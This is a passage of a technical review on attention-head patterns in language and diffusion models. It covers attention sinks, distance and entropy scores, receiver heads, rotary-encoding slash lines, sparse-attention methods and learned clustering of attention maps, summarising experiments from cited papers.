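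In the flat causal head, the first tenth of the tokens receives about 33% of the attention and the last tenth about 0.5%, even though each token attends equally to all the tokens available to it. The mutual information, −(G + V), is about 0.58 instead of 0, because a token's position determines which tokens it can attend to. A causal head is therefore best compared with the values for a flat causal head rather than a flat bidirectional one.

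The effect on D matters more for the studies below. Under a causal mask, the first token is the farthest from every position, so a head that attends only to the first token has the lowest possible D, −1/2. Any head with more than half of its weight on the first token has a lower D than the flat head, wherever the rest of its weight goes. A ranking by distance therefore places such heads at the far-looking end.

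### Attention sinks

Heads that give a large share of their attention to one token regardless of its meaning are very common. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it is usually the first token, often a marker that only signals the start of the input. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to that marker. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sinks also form on full stops and line breaks.

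The mask makes the first token a convenient target for attention. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself and so takes in no information from the rest of the text. Which token comes first hardly matters. When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary token at the start of the input in seven models, more than 98% of them developed the extreme internal values that often accompany a sink, but they rarely did so in later positions.

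One explanation for sinks is that they let a head do almost nothing, like the BERT heads that attend to the separator token. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head adds little to most tokens and a lot to those after an apostrophe. If 2% of tokens followed an apostrophe, D would be about −0.49. Ranking heads by distance would place this one among the most far-looking in the model, although its visible function is to look back one token.

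Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks keep tokens from becoming too similar. Each layer mixes information between tokens, so their vectors can become hard to tell apart after many layers. To test this, they changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. When they removed the start marker, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. This fits their explanation, but a model that always trained with the marker may behave abnormally without it for other reasons.

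Sun and colleagues trained models from scratch instead, each with about 7 billion parameters. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Training | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on positions 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| With a gate that can turn each head down, depending on the input | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Only predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 count | 13.0% | 10.1 |
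| Only predictions at positions 2,048 to 4,096 count | 1.2% | 10.6 |

Sinks nearly disappeared when the model had another way to reduce a head's output, which is good evidence that they normally do this. They also became rare when the model did not have to predict tokens with little text before them. Apart from the sink, heads with sinks mostly attended to nearby tokens. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text and concentrate on short-range links. A head that uses a sink to ignore distant text can therefore have a long average attention distance.

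The two teams partly disagree about long inputs. Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, and report that their training runs confirm this. In the runs by Sun and colleagues, raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%, while excluding early positions reduced it sharply. Both results could be correct, because the length of the training texts and the positions that count towards training are different variables.

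Heads with strong sinks are often expendable. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by their average weight on the first token and removed the highest first. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6. The heads removed from Llama evidently helped it predict ordinary text in ways that the multiple-choice tests mostly didn't measure.

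Sinks also make comparisons between heads depend on whether the researcher includes the first token. Papamichalis and Ruane give an example with two rows of weights:

| Row | Entropy with the first token | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.5, 0.4995, 0.0005 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The first row is more focused if attention to the first token, the sink, is counted, and much less focused if it is not. In ten pretrained models, between 17% and 47% of judgements about which of two heads was more similar to a third also changed depending on whether the sink was counted. Anyone ranking causal heads on G or V should therefore specify how they treat the first token.

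### Ranking heads by how far they look back

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, used distance to study how Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, solves school mathematics problems. They ran the problem and the model's answer through the model and computed for each head

d = (1/|R|) Σ_t Σ_s A[t, s] · (t − s)

Here t runs over the set R of tokens in the answer, and s over all tokens up to t. This is the distance used in D, but measured in tokens rather than as a share of the input, and without the minus sign. They then took the 30% of heads with the shortest distances and the 30% with the longest, about 345 heads each, and averaged the maps within each group.

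The near-looking heads produced a sawtooth pattern along the diagonal. They looked further back at the start of a phrase, then stayed on the last few tokens within it. In "by the way", for example, "way" follows almost automatically from the two words before it. The model was also less certain about its next token at the peaks, where these heads looked further back. The average entropy of its predictions there was 0.36, compared with 0.24 expected by chance.

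This sawtooth differs from the block-diagonal maps of speech models. If each token in a block attended evenly to itself and the block's earlier tokens, the average attention distance would grow through the block and fall back to 0 at the start of the next. In Qwen, the distance is longest at the start of a phrase and then drops. The near-looking heads seem to attend to earlier context when a phrase begins, rather than pool the phrase's own tokens.

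In the averaged attention maps, the far-looking heads showed vertical stripes, meaning that many later tokens attended to the same few earlier ones. Averaging can hide differences between heads, but it would have blurred the stripes if they fell on different tokens in each head. Many of the heads must therefore share the stripes that remain.

To find the tokens that the stripes correspond to, Li, Dong and colleagues scored each token by the average attention it receives from later tokens within a limited range, which was 10 to 100 tokens ahead in their training experiments. High scores tended to fall on definitions, intermediate results and decisions about how to proceed.

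The team then used 70 problems to test whether these tokens matter. They forced the model to write each of its most likely tokens at a high-scoring or low-scoring position, then let it continue from each one. They measured each continuation's overlap with the original by dividing the number of content words in both by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.534 after changes to high-scoring tokens and 0.631 after changes to low-scoring ones. Changing the high-scoring tokens altered the continuation more in 87% of trials.

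The test supports the claim that strongly attended tokens are often turning points in the solution. It does not establish that the far-looking heads carry their influence, because every head can attend to a changed token. The model's uncertainty could also explain part of the difference. High-scoring tokens often come at or just after the points where the near-looking heads look further back (53% of the time, compared with 37% by chance), and the model is less certain there. The alternative tokens there probably differ more in meaning, so forcing one would change the continuation more even if no head attended to it strongly. Comparing positions with equal uncertainty would separate the two explanations.

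A training experiment gives some independent support. Li, Dong and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and multiplied the learning signal of selected tokens by 1.5:

| Tokens with a stronger learning signal | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4 |
| Random tokens | 39.6 |
| The 40% with the highest scores | 42.1 |
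| The 40% with the lowest scores | 33.1 |

The stripes thus identify tokens that are useful to train on, which random selection does not.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the same kind of column without using distance to choose the heads. They studied a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and 1,920 heads, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on ten hard mathematics problems. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 144 sentences. They scored each head in four steps:

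1. Average the attention weights between every pair of sentences, which turns the map of tokens into a map of sentences.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later ones, leaving out those close by.
3. Compute the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few sentences receive far more than the rest.
4. Average the kurtosis over all the solutions.

Kurtosis is the average of (x − μ)⁴ divided by the square of the average of (x − μ)², where μ is the mean of the values x. For attention over 20 sentences, the kurtosis is 18.1 if one sentence receives all the attention, 8.1 if two share it equally, and 1 if ten share it equally.

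Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. These are similar to vertical heads, but kurtosis and V can give different results. Multiplying all the averages by the same number leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so a head can send most of its attention to a sink or to neighbouring tokens and still count as a receiver head. V would mainly reflect the attention sent to the sink or the neighbouring tokens.

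The property is fairly stable. Heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads, although randomly chosen heads reached 0.45. The favoured sentences mostly contained plans, doubts or checks of earlier work, while sentences with calculations received little attention.

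Attention alone does not show that a sentence matters, so the team measured each sentence's effect in two other ways. First, they had the model write 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 starting just before it, then compared the two sets, excluding continuations where the model wrote nearly the same sentence again. Second, they blocked all attention to the sentence in every head and measured how the predictions for later tokens changed.

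Sentences that received more attention from the receiver heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences, but the link was weak, with average rank correlations of 0.22 for rewriting and 0.19 for blocking. The rewriting correlation was positive in 18 of 20 solutions, so the link is consistent, but it is too weak for attention from these heads to be a good guide to any single sentence's importance. A sentence's position also affects its score. A late sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow, which raises it.

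Removing heads tested whether the model needs them. Bogdan and colleagues compared receiver heads with equal numbers of other heads from the same layers, on 32 problems:

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference of almost ten points at 512 heads was statistically significant. It may be an underestimate, because more than half the heads in some late layers were receiver heads, so the comparison group had to include some of them. But 512 heads are over a quarter of the model's heads, and removing the comparison group also caused a 27-point drop. Receiver heads therefore matter somewhat more than other heads in the same layers, but most of the damage comes from removing so many heads.

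It is unclear whether training a model to reason creates receiver heads. In one pair of models, these heads gave the most attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in its base model. A second pair, based on Llama 8B, did not differ in this way.

### Two meanings of "global"

Li, Dong and colleagues call their far-looking heads globally focused. The speech studies use "global" for flat attention, so they would class many of these striped heads as vertical. The overlap with receiver heads supports this, since tokens that stood out in the far-looking heads also stood out in the receiver heads 61% of the time, compared with 22% by chance.

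The causal mask makes overlap between far-looking and vertical heads likely. A flat causal head, which spreads its attention evenly over the allowed positions, has an average distance of a quarter of the input length, while a head that attends to a column near the start can approach half. Vertical heads with early columns therefore rank as farther-looking than flat heads. In Mockingjay, the global heads found to be least important were flat, so that finding does not carry over to heads called global only because they look far back.

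The distance score also groups heads that have little in common. The far end can contain heads that attend to an important earlier definition, nearly idle sink heads, and heads such as the apostrophe detector that act on the previous token. The formula that Li, Dong and colleagues use to choose heads does not exclude the first token, so their far group may include all of these. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the remaining weights would help. For example, the head in the earlier table with 80% of its weight on the first token and 20% on the current one would go from a D of −0.40 to 0.

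*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) excludes the sinks in this way for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens. About half of the remaining attention goes to the current token and its surroundings. Nearly half of the heads still mainly read content far back in the text, and most of the others work locally, so sinks do not account for all far-looking heads in this model.

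### Removing near and far heads in diffusion language models

Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, directly tested when far-looking heads matter. A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, so it needs no causal mask and can use text on both sides of a position. The first token is therefore not always the farthest token from a given position, and the bidirectional values of D apply.

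They built 700 short documents in which the evidence for filling a gap is about 5 to 300 tokens away from it. The middle of each document has a passage with three missing names: a project's codename, its release channel and the person who approves it. A sentence before the gap links a client to a project, and sentences after it give that project's details. The model has to identify the project, then find its details among similar statements about other projects.

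The accuracy of the main model, LLaDA-8B, fell as the evidence moved farther from the gap, even though the model could see the whole document. Jeon and Ham then computed each head's average attention distance over all positions and filling-in steps. They call the top 25% of heads in each layer global and the bottom 25% local, so they again rank heads by distance rather than flatness.

The ranking of heads by distance hardly changed between documents. The average rank correlation between pairs of documents was 0.94, so distance seems to be a stable property of a head. But all 700 documents follow the same template, and more varied texts might give a lower correlation.

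Labels based on entropy can be much less stable. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call a head "rigid" if its attention entropy stays below 0.00001 throughout the input, and "dynamic" otherwise. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same head could be rigid on one text and dynamic on another. The rule probably contributes to this instability, because a single segment above the threshold makes a head dynamic, whereas one unusual segment changes an average distance only a little. Xu and colleagues compute entropy from a compressed version of the attention map, so their values are not directly comparable with G.

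Jeon and Ham next set the outputs of either the far-looking or the near-looking heads to zero. Removing the far-looking heads reduced accuracy much more, and the gap widened as the evidence moved further away. Two other diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-1.5, showed similar trends. Removing the far-looking heads also did much more damage in some layers than in others.

The order is reversed in speech, where removing the heads that stay closest to the diagonal hurt Mockingjay and TERA the most. The tasks explain much of the difference. The sound around a frame usually identifies its phoneme, but the words around one of these gaps do not reveal the codename. A head's importance therefore depends on where the information needed for the task is, and neither result shows that near-looking or far-looking heads are more important in general.

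The experiments also differ in how they selected heads. Yang and colleagues ranked all the heads of a model together, while Jeon and Ham removed the same number from every layer. Jeon and Ham's far group may also mix several shapes, since flat heads, heads with a column at the edge and heads that match a client's name with a distant mention of it can all have long average distances. Only the matching heads do what the task obviously requires. Measuring G and V for the removed heads would show which shapes the model lost.

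In a further experiment, Jeon and Ham strengthened heads instead of removing them. For each far-looking head in the layers where those heads mattered most, they removed the part of its output that the near-looking heads could reproduce, and added 30% of the remainder back to the original output. They compared this with strengthening the near-looking heads instead, and with treating far-looking heads in the layers where they mattered least:

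| Heads strengthened in LLaDA-8B | Ruler, a test with long texts | GSM8K, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 46.7 |
| Far-looking, most sensitive layers | 29.5 | 48.4 |
| Near-looking | 26.0 | 47.6 |
| Far-looking, least sensitive layers | 23.4 | 44.8 |

Strengthening far-looking heads helped only in certain layers, so a head's distance alone does not determine whether strengthening it helps the model.

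The benefit was also smaller and less consistent in Llama-3.2-3B, which has a causal mask. It scored 21.8 on a long-text test without the change and between 21.1 and 21.9 with it, depending on the strength of the change. Jeon and Ham suggest that diffusion models gain more because much of the text near a gap is still missing in the early steps. Attention sinks could be another reason, since a distance ranking in a causal model is likely to select heads that mostly attend to the first token. Repeating the selection without that token would test this.

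## Language-model heads that fit none of the three types

Several common attention patterns in language models match none of the three types. Some heads attend sharply to the token a fixed number of positions back, sometimes hundreds. Others combine this pattern with vertical columns in the attention map, or change their pattern from one text to the next.

### Sharp lines at any distance

A slash line is a line parallel to the main diagonal, and its lag is the number of positions that each token looks back. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, measure the strength of such a line by averaging the weights along it:

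slash score at lag Δ = (1/(T − Δ)) Σ_i A[i, i − Δ]

The sum runs over positions i from Δ + 1 to T, and the result is averaged over many texts. A head is slash-dominant at lag Δ if its score reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and 500 texts of 6,000 tokens, Cheng and colleagues found slash-dominant heads in all three models they examined (Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), all at lags below 5. They left out the first four positions because attention sinks would have distorted the averages.

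Dividing by T − Δ averages over only the tokens that have another token Δ positions before them, so a perfect line scores 1 at any lag. D measures distance, not the presence of a line, and gives very different values. The table compares three causal heads on 1,000 tokens. In the second head, the first 500 tokens attend to themselves because there is no token 500 positions before them.

| Head | G | V | D | Highest slash score |
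|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the previous token | 0 | −6.91 | −0.001 | 1 |
| All weight 500 tokens back | 0 | −6.21 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Flat, causal mask | 5.91 | −6.49 | −0.25 | 0.007 |

The line at a lag of 500 tokens, half the input's length, has the same D as the flat head, −0.25, if the first 500 tokens attend only to themselves. If they attended to any other tokens, D would be lower. A line at a lag of 900 could have a D of −0.09, the same as a line at a lag of 100, because only a tenth of the tokens have a token that far back to attend to. G separates the line at lag 500 from the flat head, but the ranking rule has no type for it. Its V is slightly higher than the flat head's, so it could be labelled vertical without having a single strong column.

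### How rotary position encoding creates a line

A plain dot product between a query and a key ignores where the two tokens are. Many language models add this information with rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a clock face. Before the dot product, it turns each arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed speed for that pair. Moving both tokens ten positions along turns both arrows by the same extra amount, so the angle between them stays the same. The score before the softmax therefore depends on the two vectors and on the distance between the tokens:

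score(i, j) = Σ_l a_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

Here θ_l is the speed of pair l, a_l is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and φ_l is the angle between them before turning. In a common version with 64 pairs, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

In most heads, a_l and φ_l vary with the tokens, but in slash-dominant heads they hardly do, because the queries and keys are nearly the same for every token before the rotation. The score therefore depends almost entirely on distance, and a distance with a high score appears as a line. In each of the three models, a single direction accounted on average for more than 90% of the total squared size of the queries or the keys in these heads.

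An invented head with two pairs shows how the line arises. One pair turns once every 4 tokens, the other once every 6, and both peak at lag 1:

| Lag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Second pair | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

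The two pairs agree fully at lag 1 and then not again until lag 13.

If this account is right, the lines should not depend on the text's content. Cheng and colleagues tested this with random tokens. The slash scores were generally at least as high as on real texts, and most heads kept at least half of their original score. When the researchers switched off the rotation for a few pairs at a time, the scores fell most with fast pairs, less with medium-speed pairs, and least with slow pairs.

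The shape of a slash-dominant head's attention thus reveals little about the text, but the head can still process the text in a useful way. In the best-known case, a head passes information about each token to the next one. A later head can then use this information to find earlier occurrences of the current token and what came after them.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, dispute that diagonals need fast pairs. They prove that if queries and keys both change little from one position to the next, the score changes little when both positions move forward by one. But a flat map has this property too. Similarity between neighbouring queries and keys keeps scores nearly constant along each line parallel to the diagonal, while the pairs' speeds help determine whether any of those lines stands out. The two explanations are therefore largely compatible.

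The same paper gives the spacing between parallel lines, when one pair dominates the score, as the length of that pair's full turn, 2π/θ. In Qwen2.5, this is about 10 tokens for pair 2 and 18 for pair 5. When the researchers moved a head's dominant component from a very slow pair to fast ones like these, the head's single diagonal became a set of parallel lines.

### Faint lines and ghosts

Distant lines are much fainter than those near the diagonal, so Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.001 to find them. They searched only lags from 500 to 5,000, because almost every head would pass this threshold at short lags. One head in Qwen2.5 has lines at lags 937 and 1,934. By the same formula, a flat causal head scores about 0.0004 at a lag of 1,000 in a text of 6,000 tokens. A line that only just passes receives about three times as much attention as it would in a flat head, but only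 a thousandth of each token's total.

Some of these lines may be side effects. In the example with two pairs, a head tuned only to the previous token also gets a peak at lag 13. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such repeats "ghost" sub-diagonals. They prove that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many lags come arbitrarily close to the highest score. To remove the ghosts, they ignore each pair's contribution beyond its first full turn, which would eliminate the peak at lag 13 in the example.

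Without retraining, this change raised the average score on a set of long-text tests for four of five models. Qwen3-8B gained the most, rising from 35.7 to 40.0, and the other three gained between 0.5 and 1.2 points. Llama3.1-8B fell from 38.2 to 35.2. The change affects every head, including those without slash lines, so the effect of the ghosts can't be isolated from these results.

In a smaller experiment, Du and colleagues trained models on number sequences in which each number depends only on the previous four, then lengthened the input from 2,048 to 4,096 positions. A standard model kept 76.7% of its attention to nearby positions, and one trained with the cut-off kept 82.8%. This supports the idea that ghosts draw attention away from nearby tokens as texts get longer. A distant line that persists on random tokens could be either useful or a ghost, since both come from the position encoding.

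### Columns and lines in the same head

Kovaleva and colleagues' catalogue of BERT attention maps already included a mixed class, vertical plus diagonal. Mixed heads later became important in work on speeding up attention. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, and in 2024 a model with 8 billion parameters needed 30 minutes on one A100 processor to read a prompt of a million tokens. *MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to 3 minutes by computing only the parts of each map that were likely to matter.

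Each head was assigned one of three patterns. A-shape heads attend to the first tokens and to a window of recent ones. Vertical-slash heads attend to particular tokens (columns) and to tokens at particular distances back (slash lines). Block-sparse heads attend to scattered square regions of the attention matrix. A head mostly keeps its pattern across prompts, but its columns and lines move. In one prompt of 128,000 tokens, the strongest 4,096 columns held 96.8% of the attention, but the same columns held only 83.7% in another prompt.

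The method therefore has to locate the columns and lines anew for each prompt. It computes full attention for the last 64 queries only, then adds up the weights down each column and along each lag. Here is a small version with the last two queries of a six-token text:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Key 5 | Key 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Query 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
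| Column total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Column 2 has the highest column total, 0.8. Lag 1 has the highest total among the lags, also 0.8 (query 5 to key 4 and query 6 to key 5). The method would keep column 2 and the line at lag 1 for the whole text and skip the rest. It assumes that earlier queries behave like the last ones, so it misses a column that matters only in the middle of the text.

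### Choosing a pattern by its output

Jiang and colleagues assigned each head a pattern by comparing outputs rather than by measuring shape. They computed the head's output with full attention and with several sparse versions that required similar amounts of computation, then chose the sparse version whose output was closest to that of full attention. They did this once per model, on a single artificial prompt of 30,000 tokens, and classified more than 90% of the heads as vertical-slash.

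That share doesn't mean that 90% of the heads have visible columns and lines. The vertical-slash pattern fits both a pure column and a pure previous-token line, so it can include heads that V and D would place at opposite ends. It also had more chances to be selected, because the search included four versions of it, with different numbers of columns and lines, and only one version of each of the other two patterns.

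The criterion also takes the value vectors into account, which no shape score does. If a head puts most of its weight on a sink with a tiny value vector, leaving out that column hardly changes the sum of the weighted values. But it changes how the softmax divides the remaining weight, so the sparse version may still need the column. The criterion selects a pattern that reproduces the head's output with little computation. Two heads with different maps can therefore get the same pattern, and allowing more computation could change the pattern selected for the same map.

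The method does allow a test of what columns and lines contribute. The table shows scores for a Llama-3 model on ten long-text tasks, with the hardest retrieval task (finding the value that belongs to a given key) listed separately:

| Attention computed | Average of ten tasks | Key-value retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 38.2 | 14.4 |
| Best pattern for each head | 38.8 | 12.8 |
| Vertical-slash for all heads | 37.1 | 5.0 |
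| Best patterns, but only one column in vertical-slash heads | 35.9 | 4.2 |
| Best patterns, but only one slash line in vertical-slash heads | 18.6 | 0.0 |

Losing most of the slash lines did far more damage than losing most of the columns. This resembles the speech results, where diagonal heads mattered most. However, the software computes each slash line in blocks of 64 by 64 positions, so the comparison is between columns and wide bands that include many neighbouring lags.

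### Labels that change with the prompt

A later method, FlexPrefill, chooses a new pattern for every head on each prompt. *FAST-Prefill* (Jayanth and Prasanna, 2026), which presents a hardware version, describes how the method works. For the last 128 queries, it compares the true attention to each block of text with a quick estimate made from averaged queries and keys. If the two are close enough, it uses the estimate to pick blocks. Otherwise it falls back on the vertical-slash pattern. A head labeled vertical-slash may therefore have columns and diagonal lines, but the label shows only that the estimate was poor.

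*VSPrefill* (Chen, 2026) replaces the sample of last queries with a small network. The network uses the keys and values to predict the total attention in every column and at every lag, and was trained on the true totals. The selected columns and lines vary with the text, the layer and the model. On two models, the method kept 98.35% of the accuracy of full attention and was 4.95 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

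Dividing the column totals by the length of the text gives the average row from which V is computed. Dividing the lag totals by the length gives the share of attention at each distance, and the average distance weighted by these shares is −D times the length. Chen does not connect the totals to the older scores in this way, but the connection suggests an extra score, the entropy of the lag shares. D is −0.25 for both the line at lag 500 in the earlier table and the flat causal head, but this entropy is 0.69 for the line, since half its attention is at lag 0 and half at lag 500, and 6.49 for the flat causal head.

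Full-length columns and lines also sometimes describe attention poorly. *VecAttention* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) compared several patterns in models that interpret or generate video. With the same number of map entries, short vertical segments of 128 queries captured more attention than columns and lines that run through the whole map, so a column can be strong for one stretch of the input and disappear in the next.

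Averaging scores over inputs hides changes of this kind between texts. Suppose a causal head attends only to the first token in half of the texts and only to the current token in the other half. With 100 tokens per text, V is 0 and D is about −0.5 in the first group, while V is −4.61 and D is 0 in the second. The averages are −2.30 for V and −0.25 for D, which describe neither kind of map. Yang, Liu and Lee could average over recordings because the maps of their speech heads looked alike. Studies of language models should also report the spread of each head's scores across texts.

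Yang, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between steady and erratic heads to their queries. If a head's queries stay similar from one token to the next, its attention tends to follow columns or diagonals. If they change abruptly, its attention jumps around the text, as in heads that retrieve particular facts. They added this similarity measure to an existing method for removing whole layers, removing layers with steadier queries first. With 28% of Llama-3.1-8B removed, average accuracy on four tests was 59.1%, compared with 53.5% for the existing method alone. With 39% of Qwen-2.5-7B removed, the gain was only 0.4 points. The results suggest that steady attention is often easier to remove, although removing a layer also removes its feed-forward network.

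### Learning the patterns from millions of maps

All these methods start from shapes that people had already noticed, but *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to find the patterns. The researchers used StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, and treated each attention map as a picture. Their network is a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture much as Mockingjay fills in hidden audio. They trained it on 72 million maps with half of each hidden. They first took the logarithm of the attention weights, because otherwise a few very strong columns dominated and the network failed to learn the rest.

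The trained network summarises a map in 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues collected maps for 11 tasks, such as completing a variable name, an operator or a closing bracket in Java code, with 10,000 inputs per task. They grouped each head's maps separately, about 110,000 per head.

Many groups showed the familiar diagonals and columns, sometimes both in one map. Others contained square-like structures with strong diagonals, which varied in size and appeared in different heads. When the input was random tokens, the squares disappeared and few clear structures remained, so the squares seem to depend on the content or structure of the code. Slash-dominant heads, by contrast, keep their lines on random tokens. Katzy and colleagues suggest that the squares may indicate meaningful computation, but the evidence is a visual comparison of example maps, which does not show that the model uses them.

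Most heads in the smallest model had only a few groups of maps, while many heads in the 7-billion-parameter model had a wide variety, especially in later layers. The largest model had fewer such heads, though some were still very varied. A single label would describe these varied heads badly. But the number of groups is not the number of functions, because the network compares whole pictures and so put similar squares of different sizes into separate groups.

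### Predicting and changing the model's answers

To find out whether the groups relate to performance, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether StarCoder2's answer was correct, using only the group each head's map fell into. Half of the collected answers were correct, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was between 55% and 70%, depending on the task. It was highest when StarCoder2 had to complete the end of a line, and near the bottom of the range for variable names and text strings. The maps clearly contain some information about errors, but too little to rely on for most purposes.

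The team then switched off the heads that had most influenced the classifier and measured the effect on 1,000 answers that were originally correct and 1,000 that were wrong. Removing a few heads improved accuracy, at best giving the 15-billion-parameter model 271 more correct answers on the end-of-line task, or 13.6% of the 2,000. Removing more suddenly made every correct answer wrong. For the 3-billion-parameter model on this task, that happened after 200 or 400 of its 720 heads were removed, depending on the order of removal. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline.

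Half of the test answers were wrong by design and had room to improve, so the gain looks larger than it would in ordinary use if the model is usually right. Accuracy rose at first whether the team removed heads whose patterns pointed to correct answers or heads whose patterns pointed to errors. The classifier therefore seems to find heads that matter for the task, but not to show whether they help. Katzy and colleagues suspect that removing a few heads settles a competition between alternative circuits, and that the collapse comes when the last working circuit breaks, but they did not test this.

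### Learned groups and simple scores

Katzy and colleagues criticise categories based on inspection or hand-written rules, and cite Gopinath and Rodriguez as an example. They argue that such methods do not scale and can miss new or subtle patterns. The squares support the second point, because they would count as global under the written definition but look nothing like the global maps that Gopinath and Rodriguez show.

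The first point applies to sorting maps by eye but not to G, V and D. A computer can calculate these scores for millions of maps with a few sums and logarithms per entry and no training. The autoencoder took almost 100 hours of processor time to train, not counting the grouping. It also works only with inputs of exactly 256 tokens, so its maps could not show the slash lines at lags above 500. The study covers one family of models and one programming language.

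The groups also come without explanations, so a researcher who finds that a head's map belongs to its fourth group still has to look at examples to learn what that means. The fourth group of another head may mean something else. By contrast, a V of −0.7 in any head of any model means that the head's total attention is as concentrated as if it fell evenly on two columns. Taking logarithms also makes the groups harder to interpret because it enlarges differences between tiny weights, so two maps could land in different groups because of details that barely affect the head's output.

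Katzy and colleagues did not test simpler descriptions of the maps, so it is unknown how much of the 55 to 70% accuracy depends on the learned groups. This could be tested by giving the same classifier each head's G, V and D for the same inputs. Mallat and colleagues detected synthetic speech using only the entropy of each head, which suggests that simple scores could do fairly well.
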